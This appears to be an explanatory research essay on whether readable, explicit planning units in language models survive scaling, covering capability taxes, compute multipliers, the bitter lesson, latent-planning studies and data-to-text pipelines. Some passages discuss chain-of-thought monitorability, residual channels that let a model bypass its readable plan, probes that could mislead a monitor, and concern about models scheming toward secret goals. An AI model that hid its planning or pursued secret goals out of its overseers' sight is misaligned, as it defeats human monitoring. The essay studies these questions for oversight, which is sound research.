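# Whether Readable Planning Structure in Language Models Survives Scaling and Competition

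## Explicit plans in language models and the meaning of a capability tax

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Most models predict it directly from the preceding words, and any planning stays inside the network. A smaller group of models first predicts something about the upcoming text, such as its topic or sentence type, and then uses that prediction as an extra input when writing. When people can read the prediction, they learn something about the output before the model writes it.

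Whether designs of this kind last as models grow depends largely on how much capability models lose by using them. Describing that loss requires some terms from language model training and a definition of "plan" narrow enough to be useful.

### How language models learn, and what compute buys

Software first cuts text into *tokens*: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In *next-token prediction*, the model takes a run of tokens and returns the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A sampling program picks one, adds it to the run and calls the model again. Between input and output, the network represents each position as a list of numbers, its *hidden state*. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains that the hidden state summarises the token and its context. The lists are long (4,096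 numbers per token in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters), and nobody assigns the numbers a meaning.

The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts the next token. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and developers average it over all positions. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5%. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss.

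Compute buys a lower loss in two ways, through more parameters or through more text. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, so at a fixed budget one comes at the expense of the other. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained over 400 models to find the best split, and modelled the final loss as

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

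Here $E$ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) equates it with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. This work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is exactly the ratio for Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The ratio hardly changes with scale because the two exponents are nearly equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this by fixing the budget and minimising the loss over $N$. With both exponents near 0.35, the ratio is 20 if $B$ is about 2.85 times $A$. *Compute-optimal scaling* is the curve of the lowest reachable loss against compute, which results when developers divide every budget well between parameters and tokens.

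### What counts as an explicit plan

Ordinary language models also plan, in a sense. To finish a rhyming couplet, a model has to work toward a word that rhymes with the previous line. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls this latent planning because it happens entirely in the model's hidden activations, where researchers can detect it only indirectly, by training probes on the activations or transplanting them from one run into another. *What's the plan?* (2026) likewise calls planning implicit if the plan is part of the hidden activations and explicit if the model outputs it.

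An *explicit plan unit* is a separate variable or piece of text, covering more than one token, that a model predicts before the words and then uses in writing them. This is slightly wider than "something the model outputs", because the variable may stay inside the network so long as the model has a distinct step for predicting it. A survey, *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), gives the general form under the name plan-then-generate. A planner draws a plan $z$ from the context $c$, and a generator then draws the text $y$ token by token:

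$$z \sim P_{\text{planner}}(z \mid c), \qquad y \sim P_{\text{generator}}(y \mid z, c)$$

A chain of thought, the text some models write while working towards an answer, contains plan units in this sense wherever it describes what the answer will do.

### Who sets the unit, who can read it, and whether it binds

Designs differ in how much of a unit's definition people specify and how much is learned. In *Learning to Plan for Language Modeling from Unlabeled Data*, Cornille, Moens and Mai (2024) used sentences as units. They turned every sentence in a set of Wikipedia articles into a vector, sorted the vectors into 1,024 clusters, and trained a small separate network to predict the next sentence's cluster. People thus chose the unit boundaries, and an algorithm found the kinds of unit. The Intern-NCP Team's *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar mixture with much smaller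 units. The designers fixed each unit at four tokens, and the model learns the values a unit can take. The same report lists the Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net among models in which the network also sets the boundaries, so that chunks vary with the input. At the other extreme, people write down both the units and the list of permitted topics.

The content of a plan can be text, a labelled concept or an unlabelled vector. An invented passage makes the difference plain:

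Ada Brandt was born in Lucerne in 1931. She studied chemistry in Zurich. From 1958 she ran the laboratory of a dye works in Basel.

Written as text, the plan might be "Give her birthplace and year, then what she studied, then her main post." Anyone can read this and object to it. Written as labelled concepts, the plan is three entries from a fixed list: Origin, Education, Career. These labels come from Cornille and his co-authors, who examined the ten largest of their 1,024 clusters and found that most matched a familiar part of a Wikipedia article. They added the names afterwards, and the model itself uses only the vector at the centre of each cluster. Some clusters are less tidy, such as one that collects Italian people and places and another that consists of acronyms. Madsen and colleagues built a library of over 33,000 named concepts first, then trained a model to use it. Their layer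 acts on each token as the model writes it, so strictly it is a *concept bottleneck*, a layer that passes the prediction through a set of concepts, rather than a forecast of text to come. It raises the same question of a capability tax.

When the plan for the Brandt passage consists of unlabelled vectors, a reader can't tell what it means. If every word and full stop counts as one token, the passage has 28 tokens, or seven groups of four. The fourth group is "in Zurich. From", which spans two sentences. After processing the first three groups, the model predicts a vector for the fourth by mixing entries from 32 *codebooks*, finite sets of learned vectors, with 128 entries in each. The plan for that group is therefore 32 sets of 128 weights over entries that have no names. Someone might later find out what a given entry tends to do, but that would take the same kind of investigation as interpreting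 an ordinary hidden state.

Readability also comes in degrees. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures two components of it in written reasoning. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. The plan "Write about her life" is perfectly legible but leaves out almost everything a person would need to produce the Brandt passage.

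A plan is *binding* when the output has to pass through it. The plan-then-generate formula does not guarantee this, because the generator receives the context $c$ as well as the plan $z$ and may rely on $c$ alone. Cornille and colleagues found that their model wrote a sentence of the planned type about 40% of the time when they trained it with the true sentence types as plans, and about 20% when they trained it with the planner's own predictions. A *residual channel* is a path by which information reaches the output without passing through the readable part of the model. The NCP model has no readable part, but it has a similar path around its plan, because the decoder adds the predicted vector to each token's ordinary hidden state, which keeps its own route to the output. Madsen and colleagues keep a residual channel open and measure it. Their layer splits the hidden state into named concepts,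 further concepts that the model finds for itself, and a remainder, and each output score is exactly the sum of the three contributions.

Whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning varies with the task. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes a model's propensity to write out its reasoning from the necessity of doing so. When a problem is too hard to solve inside the hidden states, the model has to work through it in the text. On an easier problem, it may write a tidy explanation but reach the answer another way.

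*Inspectability* is the extent to which a person or a monitoring program can read a model's internal state or plan. A readable plan is of little use for oversight if the output doesn't follow it, which is why OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. By this definition, a readable plan that predicts a fifth of the output's sentences would not score highly.

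### The tax and its currencies

A *capability tax* is how much worse a design performs than the best unconstrained alternative, stated most directly as a higher loss at equal compute. Loss is easy to measure, but it is an imperfect proxy for what people want from a model. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* records three successive configurations in a late stage of training whose training loss fell while their results on downstream tasks got worse, which the team attributes to a mismatch between the training text and the tests.

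The same tax can be measured by the *compute multiplier*, which is how many times as much training compute the constrained model needs to reach the same loss as the unconstrained one. The AI industry also uses this term, but for efficiency gains. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei uses it this way in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), so that a 2x multiplier halves the cost of a given result. He adds that every frontier company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and once in a while a very large one of about 10x. Measured as a tax, a 2x improvement is a multiplier of 0.5, and any design with a multiplier below 1 needs less compute than the unconstrained model. The NCP team claims a 1.74-fold gain in efficiency, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 0.57.

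The tax can take a third form, extra compute at each use. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons at greater length can reach roughly the capability of a larger model that reasons briefly, and that the smaller one is easier to monitor. The smaller model takes more compute to run, and OpenAI calls this a monitorability tax, a phrase it also uses for the slight drop in capability that remains. A developer trains a model once but uses compute for every answer, so inference compute grows with use. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) minimises training and inference compute combined for a fixed loss. The standard Chinchilla recipe is close to the best choice when a model will process far fewer tokens in use than it saw in training, but not when the model is heavily used. With heavy use, an overhead on every answer matters more than one on the training run.

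### From a loss gap to a compute multiplier

Researchers mostly report loss, while developers budget in compute, so a conversion is useful. Madsen and colleagues fitted a power law to the compute-optimal loss of their plain autoregressive models, the ordinary kind that writes from left to right, and obtained an exponent of −0.060. If $L \propto C^{-0.06}$, a model whose loss is $r$ times higher needs $r^{1/0.06}$ times the compute to catch up. The exponent $1/0.06$ is about 16.7, and so:

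| Loss higher by | Compute needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.18 times |
| 2% | 1.39 times |
| 5% | about 2.3 times |
| 10% | about 4.9 times |

Loss falls so slowly with compute that closing a gap barely visible on a chart can cost a noticeable amount of money. On Amodei's scale, a 1% gap in loss cancels one small, routine discovery. He guessed that better methods were worth about 4x in compute a year at the time. At that rate, a factor of 1.18 in compute is about six weeks of progress, and a factor of 1.39 is a little under three months.

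The table ignores the irreducible loss, which matters a good deal for large models. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points reconstructed from a plot published by Hoffmann and colleagues. Their fit gives a floor $E$ of about 1.817, with $A \approx 482$ and $\alpha \approx 0.348$ for model size and $B \approx 2085$ and $\beta \approx 0.366$ for data. At Chinchilla's size, the two shrinking terms add up to only about 0.157. One per cent of the total loss is about 0.020, an eighth of what more compute can still remove. The formula then gives a multiplier of about 1.9 for a 1% gap and 3.5 for a 2% gap, where the table has 1.18 and 1.39. The original fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, with its lower floor of 1.69, gives about 1.7 for 1%. The multiplier depends on the floor, which nobody knows precisely. A pure power law describes small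 models fairly well locally, because most of their loss is still removable, but it can extrapolate poorly. When Madsen and colleagues extrapolated one from their small runs to their 8-billion-parameter model, it missed the real loss by 0.47, compared with 0.11 for a fit with a floor. The table's figures are therefore best read as low estimates.

### Fixed and growing taxes

Madsen and colleagues claim that their design has a "small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty", and how well a design scales depends on that distinction. Under the simple power law, if the constrained and unconstrained models share the exponent −0.060, their curves are parallel on logarithmic axes and the compute multiplier is the same at every budget. If the constrained model's exponent is −0.055 instead, the multiplier grows by a factor of about 1.23 with each tenfold increase in compute. A design that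 needs 1.2 times the compute at one budget then needs about 2.25 times at a budget a thousand times larger. Such a small difference in exponents is hard to detect in small experiments.

Some taxes shrink as models grow. If the concept library has a fixed size, the number of parameters in the concept layer grows in proportion to the network's width, while the number in the rest of the network grows with the depth times the square of the width. In the design by Madsen and colleagues, the concept layer's share of all parameters falls from about 89% in a 10-million-parameter network to about 4% in an 8-billion-parameter one.

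Once the formula includes a loss floor, it also matters whether the compute multiplier or the loss gap stays fixed as models grow. If a design needs 1.2 times the compute at every scale, its loss gap shrinks, because both curves flatten towards the same floor. At Chinchilla's size the gap would be about 0.25%. If the gap stays at 1% instead, the multiplier grows without limit. The worst case is a constraint that raises the floor itself by discarding information the output needs. More compute can then narrow the gap only to the difference between the floors.

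### Two tests of survival

Planning structure survives in the technical sense if a model that has it performs about as well as an unconstrained model at matched compute. The NCP model adds eight planning layers to the 32 layers of OLMo-3-7B. Because these layers run on only one position in four, they use about as much compute as two ordinary layers. The full model therefore has the parameters of a 40-layer network but the compute of a 34-layer one. Outperforming the original 32-layer model on the same text would prove little, since the larger model also had about 6% more compute. The NCP experiments therefore include plain 34-layer and 40-layer networks, trained as baselines, and the 34-layer one is the fair comparison for measuring a capability tax.

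The other test is whether developers choose a readable planning structure when they could do without it. A design that matches its rivals on every benchmark may still go unused because companies have already built their training and serving software around something else. Developers may also adopt planning units only to lower the loss, and unlabelled vectors can serve that purpose as well as readable ones, or better. If developers adopt a readable plan because they have no workable alternative, that doesn't show they would keep it once an alternative appeared.

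## What the bitter lesson predicts about explicit plans

The best-known reason to expect explicit plan units to disappear as models grow comes from Richard Sutton's two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, who helped create reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, reviewed 70 years of AI research. He concluded that general methods that exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the essay perhaps the most influential in the history of AI and noted that people use it to justify scaling up language models.

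### The argument and its record

Put as numbered premises, Sutton's argument runs like this:

1. Compute keeps getting cheaper. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more of it becomes available.
2. Researchers who build their own knowledge of a task into a system improve it in the short term.
3. Later the gains level off. The built-in knowledge can even hold the system back, because it tends to complicate the method and make extra compute harder to use.
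4. Search (trying many possibilities by computation) and learning (adjusting a system from data or experience) keep improving with more compute, and eventually they win.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only "meta-methods", procedures that can find structure in the world, and should leave the structure itself for those procedures to find. He gives four cases:

- In chess, massive deep search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had relied on human understanding of the game.
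- In Go, search and learning from self-play had the same success about 20 years later.
- In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract in the 1970s, and deep learning later went further in the same direction.
- In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed methods that looked for edges or other chosen features.

End-to-end models similarly displaced planning pipelines in text generation. Sutton's four examples all come from fields where a score determines which system is better, and in chess that score gave programs no credit for explaining their moves. The examples are good evidence about capability, but not about how well a design does when people want to read it as well as use it.

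Premise 3 also rests partly on how researchers behave. Sutton writes that time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other, and that people become psychologically committed to their approach. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge and then adding scalable methods does not have to be bad in principle, but in practice always has been. His explanation, which he called speculation, is that people get locked in. If he is right about the cause, a plan unit that developers can easily remove is less dangerous than one that a whole research programme depends on. He also described the lesson as an empirical observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

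### What follows for plan units

The bitter lesson applies most clearly to hand-written plan labels. Suppose someone lists the kinds of sentence that occur in biographies and trains a model to choose one before writing each sentence. The list lowers a small model's loss because it supplies regularities the model would struggle to learn. A larger model learns those regularities from the text, along with others that nobody listed, so the list stops helping. For example, Cornille and colleagues found a cluster for Italian people and places, which few people would have thought to list.

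The same prediction can be put in terms of compute multipliers. Take a design that needs only half the compute of a plain model at a small scale, and suppose again that its exponent is −0.055 against the plain model's −0.060. The compute multiplier $m$ then grows with training compute $C$ as

$$m \propto C^{0.060/0.055 - 1} = C^{1/11}$$

The multiplier starts at 0.5 and rises to only 0.62 after a tenfold increase in compute, so researchers who tested the design at both budgets would see a substantial gain each time. It reaches 1 after a $2^{11}$-fold increase, or about 2,000-fold. After a 100,000-fold increase it is about 1.4, and the design has become a disadvantage. Premises 2 and 3 describe this pattern.

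Plan units that the model learns for itself fit Sutton's advice much better. He objects to building in what people have discovered, but a learned codebook gets its content from training. The four premises don't imply that such units must lose, though the units may still lose for other reasons, for example if the groups are the wrong size.

An inspection interface, meaning any arrangement that lets people read part of what a model computes, is harder to classify. Theory and Practice's *The Bittersweet Lesson*, a blog essay about Sutton's argument, contrasts general-purpose methods with bespoke solutions that incorporate human domain knowledge. A requirement that some variables be readable contains no knowledge of chess or biography, but those variables still need names. In the library that Madsen and colleagues built, people selected which 33,000 concepts were worth naming.

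If a separate program translates finished hidden states into readable labels, the model can still compute with whatever representation works best, so premise 3 does not apply. If the output has to pass through the labels, they limit what the model can express, and Sutton's worry applies in full. Binding plans, which would be the most useful for oversight, are therefore also the most exposed to the bitter lesson.

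### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton about a week later in *A Better Lesson*, raising six objections. He mainly objects that successful learning systems still contain plenty of human design, but in a different place. Convolutional networks, the standard networks for labelling images at the time, can recognise an object wherever it appears because people designed them to apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Brooks thinks that making a network learn this from data would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. People also design the architecture and the training procedure, and they put their knowledge into the training labels.

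Sutton had written that modern vision networks keep only convolution and certain kinds of invariance, so he and Brooks agree on the facts of this case. Convolution is an assumption about form, namely that objects can appear anywhere in an image, and it contains no description of any object. A rule that a model should predict four tokens as a group is also an assumption about form, while a list of sentence types is an assumption about content. Convolution lasted where hand-made descriptions of edges and shapes didn't, which favours plan units whose content the model is free to learn. One commenter on Brooks's post wrote that the trick is to encode knowledge so that it rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. A fixed list of labels rules out a right solution whenever a good sentence fits none of the labels.

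Brooks also attacked premise 1. He wrote that Moore's law was slowing and that some computer architects put the doubling time for compute on a single chip at twenty years, up from one. This matters less than it seems, because the compute needed for a given result can fall without faster chips. Amodei guessed that better methods gave a gain of about 4x a year, which would be a large effect of this kind. But people had to invent those methods, which partly supports Brooks.

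Brooks would draw the lesson that we should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity and energy. Developers who followed his advice would count the extra compute and labeling work that a readable plan needs, and also the work of finding out later what an unreadable model does. Brooks didn't discuss inspection, but comparing models by their losses leaves out the work of inspecting them.

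### Rudin's case against a necessary trade-off

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) questioned an assumption behind the idea of a capability tax. In the 2018 preprint, she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. She argues that the best predictions often don't require a complicated black box, particularly when the data is structured and has meaningful features. TechTalks' *The dangers of trusting black-box machine learning* (2020) quotes her observation that on such problems, complex classifiers often perform no better than much simpler ones after preprocessing. She adds that more interpretability can even lead to better overall accuracy.

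Her argument is more compatible with Sutton's than it might appear. A computer can search through millions of short lists of rules to find the one that best predicts whether a patient will return to hospital, and the result is still easy to read. People specify only that the answer must be a short list of rules, and the search finds the rules.

Rudin's argument is hard to apply to language because it assumes that "meaningful features" are available "after preprocessing". In a table of patients, each column already means something, such as age or number of previous admissions, and people have done much of the work of representation before training starts. A language model starts with tokens. The token "From" in the Brandt passage means very little by itself, and the network has to build up, over many layers, a representation of the fact that a new job is about to be described. Making that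 representation readable is itself a research problem, which Rudin's classifiers avoid when they are given a good table.

The outputs also differ. A classifier returns one of a few answers, and a handful of rules may contain everything relevant to choosing between them. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, for text on any subject, so a short readable summary is much more likely to leave out something it needs. Rudin's case isn't limited to tables, and her example applications include computer vision. Her point that interpretability does not necessarily reduce accuracy still applies to language models, and it is a reason to measure the tax before assuming one. The fixed loss offset that Madsen and colleagues report is far more direct evidence of the tax's size in language models.

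### Sutton on language models and learned abstractions

Sutton only half agrees with the common view that large language models are the latest triumph of the bitter lesson. He told Patel that they are clearly a way of using massive computation, at least up to the limits of the text on the Internet, but also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which he would count as another instance of the lesson. On this view, a next-token model already relies heavily on human knowledge before anyone adds a plan to it. Plain next-token training has an advantage over explicit plan units, but he expects both to lose to systems that learn from experience.

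Sutton also conceded that models still depend a good deal on human design. When Patel asked about transfer, a system's ability to apply what it learned in one situation to another, Sutton replied that the field has very few automated techniques to promote it and that modern deep learning uses none of them. He said that when models do generalise well, it is because researchers tried different things and settled on a representation that worked. This is close to what Brooks wrote in 2019. A human choice of representation can therefore still improve a model today, although Sutton would expect an automatic method to replace it eventually.

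Explicit planning is central to Sutton's own proposal, the Oak architecture. In the abstract for his NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*, he writes that AI has to some extent lost its way and needs world models, planning and high-level knowledge that a system can learn. Oak stands for "options and knowledge", where an option is a way of behaving that covers many individual steps. The abstract of a later lecture at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, describes five steps by which an Oak agent makes its own abstractions. The agent creates a new feature, poses the subproblem of bringing that feature about, learns to solve it, learns a model of what the solution leads to, and then plans with that model.

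A household robot that has begun to detect whether a door is open might set itself the task of opening doors, then learn how to do it and that an open door gives access to the next room. It could then plan a journey with "open the door" as a single step, even though opening the door takes hundreds of small movements. That step is like a plan unit that covers many tokens.

Sutton favours systems that plan with large units, provided that people don't supply the units. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* reports that an Oak agent must start with no knowledge of any particular world. In his lecture at MIT, which The Tech (2026) reported in May, he said that agents must get more complex and discover abstractions at runtime, because the world is too big for anyone to engineer the abstractions in advance.

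None of Oak's five steps names an abstraction or checks that a person could understand it. An agent that keeps creating features while in use would also make any existing set of labels out of date. David Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from experience. In a passage quoted in TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), they consider it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought. They expect a self-learning system to find more efficient ones, which might be symbolic or continuous. This forecast has no experiment behind it. If it's correct, a binding plan in English is a temporary arrangement that developers would keep only so they could read it.

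### Plans that ordinary models already form

A separate argument against explicit plan units is that capable models don't need them, because ordinary training already produces whatever planning is useful. Part of this argument is simple probability. In the design by Cornille and colleagues, each sentence $y$ belongs to exactly one sentence type $z$, so for any preceding context $c$

$$-\ln P(y \mid c) = -\ln P(z \mid c) - \ln P(y \mid z, c)$$

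Suppose the next sentence concerns education with probability 1/2, and the exact sentence has probability 1/1,000 given that type. A model that predicts the type and then the sentence has a loss of 0.69 for the first step and 6.91 for the second, or 7.60 in total. A model that predicts the words directly should give the sentence a probability of 1/2,000, which is also a loss of 7.60. The plan therefore doesn't lower a perfect predictor's loss. It can help a real model only by making the same probabilities easier to learn or compute.

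The rest of the argument depends on what real models learn. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave incomplete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" to five models from the openly available Qwen-3 family, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The right continuation is "an accountant", and a model can reliably choose "an" over "a" only if it already represents the word that follows. The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

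Hanna and Ameisen then looked for the cause inside the models using transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express part of a model's computation as features, only a few of which are active at once. In the 14-billion-parameter model they found features for "accountant" that were active before the article and made "an" more likely. When they switched such features off, the models did worse on the "an" sentences. Amplifying them fivefold where a model had failed improved performance sharply, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

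Planning over a whole line of verse was much weaker. Hanna and Ameisen summarise earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was asked to follow a line about a carrot that ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" determined the rhyme and also shaped the words leading up to it. To test Qwen-3 for the same ability, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and amplified those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of about 60%. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the words of the original line did. The models selected a rhyme in advance without adapting the earlier words to it, and even at 14 billion parameters planning several tokens ahead was rare.

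*Where's the Plan?* is a similar study of models with up to 70 billion parameters from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. Ma and Rui trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states, to predict the rhyming word from the line break before the second line. In all three families, the signal at the line break grew with scale. They then replaced the hidden state there with one from a run heading for a different rhyme. In the Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in the largest Qwen and Llama models, because they kept relying on the rhyme word at the end of the first line. The Llama model is more than twice as big as the Gemma one, so size alone doesn't explain which models plan.

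Evidence of planning also depends on the type of text. When Ma and Rui tried to predict the token eight places ahead in general text, their probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's computation on the text so far carries about later tokens. On sentences generated from an artificial grammar, this information was mostly limited to the next few tokens. On path-finding problems, where an early choice determines whether the route works, it remained comparatively high further ahead, both in a model trained only to predict the next token and in one trained to predict several tokens at once. A probe for one exact word would also miss a plan as loose as "her education comes next". *ParaScopes* (2025) looks more broadly at what the activations of existing models encode about future text.

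All such findings need careful interpretation, because a model can contain information without using it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6, ..., where a probe could easily predict future tokens even though the task takes no planning. Barez, Wu and colleagues give the same warning about probing in general in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of neural networks. The experiments that switch features off or swap hidden states are stronger evidence than the probes, and they support the narrower claim that ordinary models plan in some tasks where planning lowers their loss, and that larger models tend to do so more.

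### What redundancy does to the two cases for explicit plans

If ordinary models plan more as they grow, an explicit plan unit adds less to a large model than to a small one. Its compute multiplier would start below 1 and gradually rise, as in the example with the two exponents. This weakens the capability case for explicit plans but doesn't refute it, because the planning that researchers have found is patchy and is strongest where rhyme or grammar requires it.

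Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason for the gaps. During ordinary pretraining, a model always receives the correct preceding tokens. If it fails to plan for "accountant" and predicts "a" instead of "an", it is penalized for that one token and then receives the correct "an" as input. Next-token training may therefore put little pressure on a model to look ahead, and an objective that rewards predicting a whole group of tokens could compensate. Only pretraining runs at matched compute can show whether it does, and whether the gain is worth the compute. Hanna and Ameisen add that training methods in which models must continue from their own earlier mistakes, such as some forms of reinforcement learning, may increase the pressure to plan.

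The inspectability case is different, because a reader can't use a plan in a model's hidden states until someone has found it, which takes a lot of work. Hanna and Ameisen needed a separately trained transcoder for each part of the network they replaced, and they recommend three terabytes of storage for anyone repeating their experiments. They write that monitoring latent planning with these methods is still a significant technical challenge, partly because few open transcoders exist for large models. Ma and Rui's probes need far fewer resources, but they were trained on 1,000 couplets to answer a single question about rhyme. They would also have misled a monitor, because in the largest Llama model they predicted the coming rhyme quite well from the hidden state at the line break, although changing that state did almost nothing to the output.

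A reader given an explicit, labelled plan already knows its content and only has to check that the output follows it. That advantage remains even if the plan doesn't make the model more capable, and it becomes more valuable as hidden planning improves. Hanna and Ameisen are concerned about scheming, in which a model works towards a secret goal, because researchers have so far caught it by reading models' written reasoning. They saw little complex planning in Qwen-3, but their largest model had 14 billion parameters, so this is weak reassurance about much larger systems.

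Redundancy makes it harder to build a readable plan that the network follows. A network that can plan in its hidden states gains little from a second plan written for people, and training does not reward following one. The designer can close the residual channels that let the network bypass the plan, which is the kind of restriction Sutton warned about, or accept that the plan may not determine what the network does.

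## Planning pipelines against end-to-end models in data-to-text generation

Data-to-text generation means turning structured data, such as a weather table or a list of facts, into prose. From the 1980s, most systems did this in separate planning stages whose outputs a person could read. End-to-end networks came later, followed by networks pretrained on huge amounts of general text. On the same test data, systems with readable plans lost their lead to pretrained networks between 2019 and 2020. These experiments support a narrower conclusion than Sutton's argument.

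### The stages of a pipeline

The oldest systems used hand-written rules and templates. Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG*, credit them with built-in faithfulness to the input, a controlled style and quick responses. But a template for one subject often doesn't work for another, and each new kind of sentence needs a new one. Neural pipelines keep the older systems' separate stages but learn most of them from examples.

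Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Neural data-to-text generation*, built such a pipeline for WebNLG, a dataset that pairs small sets of facts with texts describing them. Each fact is a *triple* of subject, relation and object. One of their examples has three:

- AC Cesena, manager, Massimo Drago
- Massimo Drago, club, SSD Potenza Calcio
- Massimo Drago, club, Calcio Catania

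The pipeline turns these into two sentences in five steps:

1. *Ordering* puts the facts in sequence. The ideal output here is "club, club, manager".
2. *Structuring* divides the sequence into sentences, with both clubs in the first and the manager's job in the second.
3. *Lexicalization* chooses the words and leaves gaps for names. Without its grammar tags, the second sentence is now "ENTITY-1 be currently manage ENTITY-4".
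4. *Referring expression generation* fills the gaps. Because the first sentence has already named Drago, this step writes "He".
5. *Realization* applies grammar rules, which give "He is currently managing AC Cesena."

The ordering and structuring stages produce explicit plan units that anyone can read. Later stages mostly have to follow these plans, because each stage works from the output of the one before. If the ordering stage drops a fact, the later stages cannot recover it.

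### How BLEU scores a text

Most comparisons in this field use BLEU, which measures how much of a system's wording also appears in texts that people wrote for the same input:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times \text{BP} \times \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \ln p_n\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the system's $n$-word runs that also occur in a reference text, and BP is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. Suppose a system writes "He now manages AC Cesena" and the reference has "He is currently managing AC Cesena". Three of the five words match, and so does one of the four word pairs, but no run of three words does, so this sentence alone scores zero although its meaning is right. Researchers avoid such zeros by pooling the counts over a whole test set, but BLEU still measures similarity of wording rather than factual accuracy, so human ratings are an important second measure.

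### The 2019 comparison

Castro Ferreira and colleagues built one version of their pipeline with gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read tokens one at a time, and another with Transformers, the design behind today's language models. They also trained end-to-end models of both types to go straight from triples to text. WebNLG has 25,298 texts in 15 subject domains, five of which occur only in the test set, so it also tests how well a system handles unfamiliar subjects. Thirty-five people rated a sample of the outputs from 1 to 7 for fluency and for how clearly the text expressed the data.

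| System | BLEU, seen domains | BLEU, unseen domains | Fluency, unseen | Meaning, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU pipeline | 55.75 | 38.55 | 4.91 | 4.67 |
| GRU end-to-end | 57.20 | 6.25 | 3.45 | 3.03 |
| Transformer pipeline | 56.35 | 38.92 | 4.05 | 3.64 |
| Transformer end-to-end | 50.79 | 5.88 | 4.32 | 3.81 |

The end-to-end GRU had the highest BLEU score of the four models on familiar domains. On unfamiliar domains, the scores of both end-to-end models fell sharply, while the pipelines kept about two thirds of theirs. Two of the researchers also read the outputs for 75 inputs. About two thirds of the pipeline texts expressed every input fact, compared with 47% for the end-to-end GRU and 39% for the end-to-end Transformer. The end-to-end GRU added information that wasn't in the input in 41% of cases, and the end-to-end Transformer did so in 53%.

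One input about the singer Ace Wilder included her birthplace, Sweden, and her occupation, songwriter. The GRU pipeline wrote "Ace Wilder, born in Sweden, performs as Songwriter." The end-to-end Transformer wrote "Test pilot Elliot See was born in Dallas and died in St. Louis."

Castro Ferreira and colleagues concluded that explicit intermediate steps lead to better texts. Their data clearly support this for GRUs, but less so for Transformers. On unfamiliar domains, raters scored the end-to-end Transformer slightly higher than the Transformer pipeline, although the differences were not statistically significant.

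It is also doubtful that planning produced the pipelines' advantage. On unseen domains, the GRU's ordering stage matched a human ordering only 10% of the time, while a random order matched 35% of the time. The structuring stage also did worse than chance. The pipelines had a rule that copied unfamiliar names directly from the input, while the end-to-end models had to generate every name. Melbourne, an earlier competition entry, also used placeholders for names but had no ordering or structuring stage, and it scored 33.27 on unseen domains. It differed from the end-to-end models in other ways too, but its score suggests that much of the gap came from how the systems handled names.

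A pipeline that made random choices at most stages had the highest BLEU score on unseen domains, 41.51, but raters gave it lower marks than the GRU pipeline for both fluency and meaning. About 80% of the neural pipelines' texts followed the decisions of the earlier stages, which is a more useful result for inspectability. This rate is much higher than the one Cornille and colleagues found for their sentence types, but each text here had only a handful of facts to arrange.

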